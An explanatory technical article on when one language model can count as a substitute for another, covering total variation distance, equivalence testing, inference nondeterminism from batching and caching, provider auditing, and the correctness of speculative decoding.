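# Distributional equivalence as a standard for substituting one language model for another: what it would require to test

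## What it means for one language model to be equivalent to another

Distributional equivalence is a standard for deciding whether one language model can replace another. Most language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and it is unreasonable to require a replacement to match the original word for word. Under the distributional standard, two models are equivalent if, for any given prompt, they give each possible answer equally often, or with frequencies that differ by less than a stated amount. The *reference model* is the original, run under stated settings, whose outputs set the standard. The *substitute model* is the one that someone proposes as a replacement or suspects has been used as one.

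### Responses as draws from a distribution

The course notes for Stanford CS324 give the classic definition of a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that software splits text into. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. The *output distribution* gives the probability of every possible response to the prompt.

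A setting called temperature changes the probabilities in the list. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* illustrates. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, a commercial service may return different outputs for the same input. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Temperature is one part of the *deployment configuration*, which covers everything besides the model's weights (its learned numbers) that affects output: sampling settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's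 text), numerical precision, software and hardware.

The rest of this section uses a small example. The prompt is "Name a mammal that lives in the sea", and each model gives only three possible one-token answers.

| Answer | Reference | Substitute | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| whale | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| shark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

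### Four standards for a substitute

The strictest standard of equivalence requires two models to return identical tokens. Some services come close to offering this for a single model by letting the user fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. According to Cohere's documentation page *predictable outputs*, consecutive requests with the same seed return the same tokens, but updates to the model behind the service may invalidate the seed. The guarantee therefore may not hold when a user wants to compare an old model with a new one. If two models returned identical tokens for every seed, their output distributions would also be identical. But identical distributions don't guarantee identical tokens. Two programs can both answer "dolphin" exactly 60% of the time and still give different answers for the same seed, because they use their random numbers in a different order.

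Two models that produce identical tokens at temperature zero may still not be equivalent. Both models in the example answer "dolphin" on every greedy call, although their distributions differ. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) raise this objection to auditing commercial services with greedy decoding, because it compares only the most likely token at each step, while users often sample.

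The next standard requires the two models to have the same output distribution. If they do, then anything computed from their responses, such as a grade, a refusal, a word count or a choice of tool, also has the same distribution, provided the prompts, configuration and scoring procedure stay as they were in the comparison. In a conversation, each response becomes part of the next prompt, so the distributions must also match on those longer prompts. The standard does not cover price or response time.

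Having equal task scores is a far weaker condition. In the example, "dolphin" and "whale" are right and "shark" is wrong, so both models score 90%, and testing accuracy could not distinguish them. Similar cases occur on real benchmarks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examined quantized models, which store their numbers at lower precision to be smaller or faster. Accuracy hardly changed, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a given task. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right.

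*Churn* is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, in either direction. It includes changes that cancel out in a net score, but when answers are sampled, churn appears even without a substitution. In the example, two calls to the reference will give one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and so will one call to each model. Churn can therefore be interpreted only against the *reference variation*, the difference that appears when the reference is compared with itself.

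The last standard is the same behaviour, which includes how often a model refuses, how it writes, which tools it calls, and what it does where safety is at stake. *AgentProv* (2026) audits a model by its tool choices. It puts the model into a set of prepared situations, records which tool it chooses in each, and compares the frequencies with those of a trusted reference. Under the conditions above, matching distributions guarantee matching behaviour. The converse does not hold, since two models can refuse the same requests in different words. Matching scores do not guarantee matching behaviour either, or the reverse. For example, two models may solve the same share of mathematics problems but refuse different requests.

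A behavioural standard also needs someone to list the behaviours that matter. The distributional standard covers behaviours that nobody thought to list, but it counts harmless rewording and even improvement as differences, because it tests whether a substitute matches the reference rather than whether it is good. A substitute that always answered "dolphin" would score 100% on the example and still differ widely from the reference.

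### Total variation distance and overlap

Exact sameness is too much to ask of most substitutes, so the standard needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a reference $P$ and a substitute $Q$ it has a simple form:

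$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| = 1-\sum_y \min\big(P(y),Q(y)\big)$$

In the example the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and half their sum is 0.1. The other form uses the *overlap*, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. It is 0.9 here, as shown in the last column of the table. The models differ most on the event that the answer is "dolphin", which has probability 0.6 under one model and 0.5 under the other.

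Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give several reasons for preferring total variation distance (TV), including that it limits both how much any metric can change and how well an observer can tell two models apart. If the distance is 0.1, substituting one model for the other changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.1. If a fair coin toss decides which model answers, an observer who sees only a single response will misidentify the model at least 45% of the time, since the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2.

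The overlap is the highest probability with which the two models can be made to agree by linking their random draws, while each still follows its own distribution exactly. Under the best linking here, both models give the same answer with probability 0.9, drawn from the shared column of the table. In the remaining tenth of cases, the reference outputs "dolphin" and the substitute outputs "whale". *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) averages this overlap over token positions to measure how closely a quantized model matches its original.

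Ordinary calls are independent, so agreement between single outputs is a poor test. Two calls to the reference agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), and a call to the reference agrees with a call to the substitute 43% of the time (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01). The 57% disagreement between the models almost entirely reflects the reference's disagreement with itself, which is 54%, so an auditor should not read it as the substitute's error rate. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the problem, in which the bound on the expected difference gains a term for each model's own spread when a comparison uses one response per model and prompt.

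At temperature zero, the reference always answers "dolphin". That answer matches the ordinary reference's 60% of the time, which is more often than two samples from the ordinary reference match each other. Yet the total variation distance between the two output distributions is 0.4. Choosing substitutes by how often their single outputs match the reference's would therefore favour a model that always gives the same answer over an exact copy of the reference.

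Many papers instead report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the example, it is about 0.023. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, because the distance can't exceed the square root of half the divergence. Here that limit is 0.107, and the true distance is 0.1. The divergence is also convenient because its value for a whole response is the sum of the expected values for its tokens. But it is infinite if the reference gives any answer, however rarely, that the substitute never gives. Price and colleagues point out that this happens routinely when software restricts sampling to the 20 or 30 most likely tokens.

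Total variation distance does not add up as neatly over tokens, but it can be bounded. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026), which is about forcing generated text to obey formal rules, proves the key step in the argument. Suppose that the next-token distributions of two models differ by at most ε at every position, and that the response has n tokens. At first the substitute writes the whole response, and then the reference model takes over one more position at a time, from the front. Each change shifts the distribution of responses by at most ε. After n changes the reference writes the whole response, so the distance between the two models' distributions over whole responses is at most nε. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for a ten-token answer. For a hundred tokens it is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. So if two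 models choose the same token "99% of the time", that alone is little evidence that their full-length answers have similar distributions.

### Finding a difference and establishing equivalence

An outsider usually sees none of these probabilities and has to work from samples. They can use two kinds of test, which are for opposite questions.

In a *difference test*, the tester presumes that the two models are the same and looks for evidence that they differ. The audit by Gao and colleagues is a test of this kind. The user draws prompts, collects responses from the reference and from the service under suspicion, and checks whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain, while holding the rate of false alarms to a chosen level such as 5%. The *power* of a test is the probability that it reaches its positive finding when that finding is true, which for a difference test means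 the probability of detecting a real difference.

A standard difference test can have very low power. With twenty calls to each model in the example, the reference will answer "dolphin" about twelve times and the substitute about ten, and the test will detect the difference roughly one time in ten. The other nine times it will find no significant evidence of a difference, which is easy to misread as a pass. As Singh puts it, "Failing to find such evidence is not evidence of equivalence."

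An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. It presumes that the models differ by at least a *margin*, the largest difference declared acceptable before anyone collects data, and looks for evidence that they differ by less. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the substitute falls short of the reference by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it exceeds the reference by as much. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to fit inside the margin. Suppose the margin for the frequency of "dolphin" is 0.15. Twenty calls to each model leave an interval of about 0.26 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit, so a sample of that size cannot establish equivalence. Failing to establish equivalence does not show that the models differ by more than the margin.

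With 1,600 calls to each model, the interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.13. That excludes zero, so the models differ, but it also lies within 0.15, so they are equivalent at that margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, provides a real example, though it compares each model's scores across the two languages rather than the scores of two models. All twelve models that scored well enough to test passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten percentage points, but difference tests on matched puzzles found a gap of at most 4.8 points for four of them.

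Equivalence then depends on the margin. At a margin of 0.05, the substitute in the example is not equivalent to the reference, and more data would make that clearer. A margin of 0.10 may suit a puzzle set with wide difficulty bands but be far too loose for a model that screens medical records. The margin cannot be derived from statistics alone, and choosing it after seeing the results would invalidate the test.

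Counting how often each response occurs is feasible with three possible answers, but not with real responses. Llama-3, a model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and Gao and colleagues give 250 tokens as a common length for a long answer. That allows so many possible responses that a modest sample may contain no duplicates. Practical tests instead compare some summary of the responses, so two models can pass and still differ in ways the summary leaves out.

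### On which prompts, and under which configuration

A claim that model B is equivalent to model A must specify a *prompt distribution*, the set of prompts with their weights. The overall distance between the models is the weighted average of their distances on the individual prompts. An average of 0.01 may mean that the models differ slightly on every prompt, or that they agree perfectly on 99 prompts in 100 and share no answers on the hundredth. The average is not useful to someone whose work consists of prompts like the hundredth. Gao and colleagues make a practical version of this criticism about short-answer benchmarks, which cover a small part of what people ask for and leave out most code, dialogue and summarisation.

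Configuration matters as much. In the example, the distance between the same two models is 0.1 at temperature 1, about 0.19 at temperature 0.5, and zero at temperature zero. Price and colleagues ran identical weights of a small open-weight Qwen model through two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and estimated the distance between 500-token responses. It was 0.37 for a coding prompt and 0.59 for a request for a story. On the story prompt, it fell from 0.86 to 0.45 as they widened the choice at each step from the 5 most likely tokens to the 100 most likely. They advise reporting any such distance together with the length, the truncation and the serving configuration, which seems a minimum requirement.

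These figures also make strict sameness hard to defend as a standard, because a model can fail it when compared with itself. An honest provider may set a temperature, apply a repetition penalty or add its own system prompt. *AgentProv* found that system prompts alone caused tests on ordinary text to falsely flag honest providers for substitution. A fair test has to start from the hypothesis that the provider's model matches any one of several accepted configurations of the reference, which statisticians call a *composite null*.

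### Why substitution happens

Cost and speed are the most common reasons for substituting one model for another. Helcig and colleagues report that their quantized models produce text 1.7 to 3.7 times as fast as the 16-bit originals, and a company that serves millions of requests will want that speedup if its customers lose nothing. In this case the provider has both models and full access to their probabilities, so it can compare them directly.

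When a developer retires a model, every customer who built on it must move to a successor, along with the prompts, filters and safety checks they tuned to the old model. The successor will behave differently, and customers have to find out in what ways.

Equivalence is hardest to verify from outside, because customers have the least access to the model. Gao and colleagues observe that most users who want Llama 3.1 405B have to rent it from a third party, since it is too large for them to run. These users see only the text they receive and what they are charged. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how a provider could exploit this by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, which no single response can reveal. Mixing also reduces the total variation distance between what the customer bought and what the customer received, in proportion to the fraction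 of requests diverted. If a provider sent one request in five to the substitute in the example, the distance would fall from 0.1 to 0.02.

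## The same model called twice

The same prompt can produce two different answers for two reasons. The software may sample both answers from the same output distribution, as it does whenever the temperature is above zero. Or the serving system (the software and hardware that run the model) may compute slightly different probabilities the second time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, separates the two because they need different controls. Fixing the seed makes the random draws repeat, but on a hosted service it usually cannot keep the probabilities the same.

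The true distance between the reference model and itself is above zero only if its probabilities change between calls. Suppose the reference gives "dolphin" a probability of 0.6 on every call. It might return "dolphin" eleven times in one set of twenty calls and fourteen times in another, but both sets come from the same distribution, so the total variation distance is zero. If heavy server load lowers the probability of "dolphin" to 0.59 and raises that of "whale" from 0.30 to 0.31, the distance between the reference under light load and under heavy load is 0.01, regardless of how many calls anyone makes.

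A customer who calls at random times gets outputs from a mixture of the quiet and busy distributions. If two samples are taken under the same mix of conditions, the true distance between their distributions is still zero. The distance is nonzero when the mix differs between samples, for example when a tester samples the reference on a Sunday night and the substitute on a Monday morning.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

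Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The hardware rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example in which eight numbers that should sum to zero produced 102 different totals when added in random orders.

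A language model adds up long lists of products at every layer, and the order of addition matters each time. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute changes in this order between calls to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results.

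Its own explanation is batching. A server groups requests that arrive together and processes them in one pass. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Each processor core can handle whole sums in a large batch, but in a small one some kernels split each sum between several cores to keep them busy, then add the partial results. The order of addition for a user's request therefore depends on how many other requests arrived with it. A kernel has *batch invariance* if it gives a request the same numerical result whatever the size of the batch, and most kernels lack it. The server would return the same output for exactly the same set of requests, but no user can see or control the whole set.

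The resulting errors are tiny and usually harmless, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 token positions, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. At each of these, the two leading tokens' logits (the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities) had been within 0.05 of each other. When they repeated the run without a batch, no top tokens changed, so the batch was responsible for all 62 changes.

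Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same model in which the most likely next token changed. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know".

The continuation then diverges, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then under realistic load. The two responses to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, but after that most pairs differed again almost immediately. Even a low flip rate per token can affect many long answers. If flips occurred independently at 0.19% per token, about 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one.

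Greedy decoding exaggerates the change in the distribution. The two runs' probabilities for "know" and "have" are only about 0.03 apart in total variation distance, but at temperature zero the distance at that position is 1, because one run always picks "know" and the other always picks "have".

The problem remains under sampling. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, recorded token probabilities while varying the other prompts in the batch. Across four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. Small shifts at each position can add up to a large distance over a long response, up to the bound of nε in the previous section.

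### How large the differences get

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of hardware and batch size under greedy decoding. They tested twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The largest effects were on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations. The standard deviation in the length of its answer to the same problem was about 9,190 tokens, averaged across problems.

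AIME'24 has only thirty problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. With 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the reasoning model's variation fell to zero on AIME'24 and to 0.12 points on MATH500.

Larger models vary too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. This count shows that the service was not deterministic, but it does not measure the distance between output distributions. The count would be 80 whether one completion appeared 921 times and the other 79 once each, or all 80 were about equally common.

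Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) report a much larger shift in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, of up to 16.6 percentage points in a benchmark score when only the inference engine (or backend, the program that loads the model and generates text) changes. They ran five models on five engines and on a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library, with the same weights, hardware and decoding instructions and one request at a time. The 16.6-point shift comes from the same DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the model's accuracy on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions.

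| Engine | GSM8K (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 33.33 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 31.82 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 31.31 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 33.84 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 35.86 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 27.27 |

Most of the gap on GSM8K came from differences in the engines' deployment configurations rather than from rounding, even though the engines were given the same instructions. By default, Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to each prompt and penalized repeated words. Removing the token raised its score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. LMDeploy added the same token, and removing it closed the gap with llama.cpp and SGLang.

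Numerical effects are easier to see on GPQA. Changing how LMDeploy breaks exact ties moved the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points, a net change of seven questions. No single numerical optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. Individual answers can also change more than net scores show. Ollama and transformers gave different answers to 27.37% of the GSM8K problems. The same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts also differed by 8.9 points between engines.

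Pape and colleagues repeated each run with twelve seeds, and on these two tests the DeepSeek model's scores did not vary within any engine. A tester who repeated the reference on a single engine would have concluded that its scores did not vary. In both this study and the one by Yuan and colleagues, greedy decoding may have inflated this model's differences in length and accuracy because it can make the model repeat itself, although substantial gaps between engines remained at a temperature of 0.7.

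### Variation from what the server did earlier

A request can get a different answer even when the server handles it alone, so batching cannot explain all of the variation. Servers commonly keep the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. This prefix caching saves a lot of computation for AI agents, which resend their whole transcript at every step. But it also changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which may change the order in which it adds numbers.

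Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, isolated this effect by running eighty multi-step tool-use tasks with greedy decoding, a fixed seed and one request at a time. With prefix caching off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and reported probabilities in all ten configurations tested. With caching on, the agent's outputs often differed from those of the uncached run. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on llama.cpp, they differed in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights, averaged over ten task orders.

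Most of the increase in divergence at 4 bits came from the arithmetic used to serve the quantized model, not from the model becoming less certain. From the 16-bit to the 3-bit version, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common, while the numerical change caused by caching grew 4.9-fold. When Patodiya ran the 4-bit weights through the 16-bit kernels, the divergence was not detectably different from the 16-bit level. A substitute may therefore vary more than the reference does, and a tester who measures only the reference will miss that.

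Repeated runs with caching on differed because of a second cache, in which llama.cpp stores whole conversations from earlier requests by default. With this store switched off, 1 of 80 tasks differed between two runs, but at its default setting 31 did. When Patodiya restored the cache to a known state, repeated cached runs matched exactly, as did repeated uncached runs, but the cached runs still differed from the uncached ones. The server's output was determined by the request and the server's history, which the request does not include.

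None of this detectably changed the model's net accuracy on GSM8K, although some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The study covers models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one consumer GPU, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial services.

### Whether to remove the variation

The direct remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the 1,000 identical requests produced one distinct completion with such kernels, instead of 80. The same forum thread reports that the time for a task rose from 26 to 42 seconds in one test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic mode, which builds on these kernels.

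Making a model's answers repeatable can slow it down considerably. Gond and colleagues found that a batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard one. They also found that the system generated 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests in a batch, but only about 415 when one of the eleven required determinism, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

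Their alternative, LLM-42, applies determinism only to the requests that need it:

1. The server generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, it holds back the recent tokens and recomputes them in a window of fixed size. The fixed size keeps the order of addition the same on every run.
3. If the recomputed tokens match, it releases them to the user.
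4. If one differs, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there.

Checking many tokens at once is much more efficient than generating them one by one, and more than half of the requests finished without rollback. The overhead grows with the share of traffic that requires deterministic output.

FP32 arithmetic also removes most of the variation, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to widen the gap between the top two tokens, which cut flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. This is a poor way to stabilise a reference, because the retrained model has a different output distribution and is itself a substitute.

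Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to deterministic inference altogether. They argue that a single repeatable answer hides how uncertain the model is and how often it fails. Rare dangerous responses may appear only when a tester samples the same prompt many times. They would prefer services to aim for *distributional reproducibility*, in which individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay stable across seeds, hardware and batches.

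The objection is right about evaluation by a single greedy answer. It is much weaker against batch-invariant kernels, which keep the probabilities fixed but let the user vary the seed. A tester can then draw many samples from an unchanging distribution, so the true distance between the reference and itself is zero on that system. But customers of an ordinary service don't use that system, so a reference measured only in deterministic mode will seem steadier than the one they have been relying on.

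### Checking the computation with a shared seed

If the random draws can be repeated, an auditor can check much more than whether two sets of answers look alike. DiFR ("divergence from reference") checks whether a provider ran a specified model in a specified way. Its main version uses a common sampling method in which the software adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, so the software picks each token with exactly its intended probability.

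The seed determines the noise. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore feed the provider's response through a trusted copy of the model and work out which token should have won at each position. If $\ell_i$ is the auditor's logit for token $i$, $g_i$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, the score for the provider's token $t$ is

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

The score is zero when the auditor would have chosen the same token, and small when rounding has changed the choice between nearly tied tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest parties. Averaged over 300 tokens, the scores distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly. A test that compares only the distributions of answers has less information to use, because many different responses are plausible under the same distribution.

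This precision requires the provider's cooperation, because the auditor needs the model's weights, the sampling settings, the seed and the provider's method of generating noise from the seed. The auditor also needs a set of correctly generated outputs from trusted hardware to measure how large the scores get from rounding alone. At temperature zero there is no noise to synchronise, so an outsider can check a provider of open-weight models without its help, as Karvonen and colleagues did in a small study of Llama 3.1 8B providers. This check does not cover how the provider samples at higher temperatures.

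DiFR cannot establish that two different models are equivalent. It assumes that the provider ran one particular computation, which is false from the start for a known successor or a quantized substitute. A high score would confirm that the computation changed, but would not show whether the new answers are acceptably close in capability or behaviour. The method can even reject a model whose output distribution matches exactly, because identical distributions do not guarantee identical tokens for the same seed. And if two models split text into different tokens, there is no common list of tokens to attach the noise to.

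### Measuring the reference against itself

To compare different models, the tester has to go back to samples and measure how much the reference varies. They should first fix the prompts, the sampling settings and the statistic they will apply to the substitute, and list the configurations that count as the reference. They should then compare the reference with itself, using the same statistic and number of calls as for the substitute.

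The number of calls matters because most estimates of distance are above zero even when the true distance is zero. In the dolphin example, if the unchanged reference is called twenty times and then twenty times again, the total variation distance between the two sets of observed frequencies will average about 0.16, which is more than the true distance of 0.1 between the reference and the substitute. With 1,600 calls in each set, it will average about 0.02. A measured distance of 0.16 between the reference and the substitute would therefore be strong evidence of a difference with 1,600 calls to each, but no evidence with twenty.

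The simplest check is to run the reference twice in a row with everything held fixed. At temperature zero on the tester's own machine, the two runs should match, and if they don't, something is uncontrolled. The tester then changes one condition at a time, such as the server load, the order of earlier requests, the type of GPU or the inference engine, and compares the results with the first two runs. If token probabilities are available, they give a more sensitive comparison than text. They can be compared only up to the first token that differs, as in the procedure of Fu and colleagues, because after that the model is responding to different inputs.

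Prompt length should vary too. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed about 54% of positions in sequences of 256 tokens and none in sequences of 512, on the same model and GPU. At some sizes, the kernels happen to add numbers in the same order with or without batching. A tester who used only the longer prompts would have wrongly concluded that the reference never varied.

Customers of a commercial service cannot choose its hardware or clear its caches, so they must spread their calls over different hours and days. A thousand calls made in one afternoon share much of the same load and history, so they provide little information about how the service varies from day to day. The analysis should treat each session as the unit, as Patodiya's does by resampling server histories as well as tasks. A shift between days may also mean that the provider has changed the model. Some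 providers return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current setup, which helps to distinguish a changed model from ordinary variation.

Pape and colleagues recommend reporting variation within an engine separately from variation between engines, since repeated runs on one engine cannot show how it differs from another. The tester can then decide how much of each to allow for, and whether to scale the margin to either. Accepting more configurations as the reference protects honest providers but reduces the test's power to detect a real change. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU as the reference for one Qwen model, their test was less able to detect that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. If a tester also accepted Ollama's default settings as a reference, the DeepSeek model's own GSM8K scores would differ by 16.6 points, and a substitute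 that scored 15 points lower would fall within that range.

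## Speculative decoding: a substitution proved to leave the distribution unchanged

Speculative decoding is a substitution proved to leave the output distribution unchanged. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). A large model normally runs once for every token, and much of each run is spent reading its weights from memory, so scoring several existing tokens takes little longer than producing one. Speculative decoding therefore has a small *draft model* write a few tokens, and the large *target model* checks them in one run. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast this way.

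The target model running alone is the reference here. The substitute is the draft and target models working together.

### The rule and the proof

Each round has five steps:

1. The draft model samples a few tokens in turn, and the software stores the probabilities $q$ that it used at each position.
2. The target model runs once over these tokens. This gives its own probabilities $p$ at the same positions and at one position beyond them.
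3. The software goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and keeps each token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, and draws one replacement from the *residual distribution*, which covers only the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely:

$$p'(x)=\frac{\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_y \max(0,\,p(y)-q(y))}$$

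5. If it keeps every drafted token, it draws one more from the target's probabilities at the extra position.

The two models of the dolphin example can serve as target and draft.

| Answer | Target | Draft | Drafted and kept | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| whale | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| shark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
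| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The software always keeps "dolphin" and "shark", because the target gives them at least as much probability as the draft model does. It keeps "whale" three times in four (0.3/0.4), so it accepts 90% of drafts overall. The other 10% are all "whale", and the software replaces them with "dolphin", the only answer the draft model gives less often than the target does. This raises the probability of "dolphin" from 0.5 to 0.6.

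The general proof follows the same two columns. The probability that the draft model proposes $x$ and the software keeps it is $q(x)\min(1,p(x)/q(x))$, which equals $\min(p(x),q(x))$. Summed over all tokens, this is the overlap of the two distributions, so the probability of a rejection is their total variation distance. The denominator of the residual distribution is the same number. The two cancel, and replacements add exactly $\max(0,p(x)-q(x))$ to the probability of $x$. In total:

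$$\min(p(x),q(x))+\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))=p(x)$$

The argument holds at every position, given the tokens already chosen, so whole responses also follow the target model's distribution, whatever their length.

Drawing the replacement from the target's ordinary probabilities would not reproduce the target's distribution. "Dolphin" would get only 60% of the rejected tenth, for a total of 0.56, while "whale" would rise to 0.33 and "shark" to 0.11.

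The proof does not require a good draft model. A bad one only makes the system slower, because the software rejects more of its tokens. If the software keeps each token with probability 0.9 and the draft model generates four at a time, each run of the target yields 4.1 tokens on average. Leviathan and colleagues used a lookup table of word pairs as the draft for a translation model. The software kept about 20% of its tokens, enough for a calculated speedup of 1.25 times. The probabilities $p$ must include the temperature and any truncation, so the guarantee applies to one deployment configuration at a time.

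### Where programs depart from the proof

Some developers rely on the proof alone. *Draft with Diffusion, Verify with Autoregressive Models* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports no accuracy figures for its system because strict rejection sampling guarantees lossless output. But the proof covers only the sampling rule, which a program can implement incorrectly.

Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, found this in published code that handles several requests at once. The software keeps a different number of tokens for each request, so the requests' position numbers and stored intermediate results can become misaligned. One program, DSD, also drew the extra token in step 5 from the draft model instead of the target. Under greedy decoding, at most 0.2% of DSD's responses matched the target's exactly, as did at most 3.5% of responses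 from another program, BSP. BSP continued "The weather today is" with "not" repeated many times. Both programs had been published with competitive speeds. ROUGE, a common score based on shared wording, can miss such failures because repetitive text still scores reasonably well.

The corrected versions matched in 90.8% to 97.3% of cases. To find out whether speculation caused the remaining mismatches, Zhang and colleagues ran 80 prompts through the vLLM serving program. With batch-invariant kernels on an H100 GPU, all 80 responses, with or without speculation, matched those of the target running alone on one request at a time. With standard kernels, 66 matched under ordinary batching and 62 under batched speculation, so batching accounted for most of the mismatches.

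Chen and colleagues claimed only that the method preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics". Under greedy decoding, numerical differences can change many outputs. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested a model that drafts and checks its own tokens, using 16-bit arithmetic. Only 45% of its responses to 1,190 prompts matched the reference throughout.

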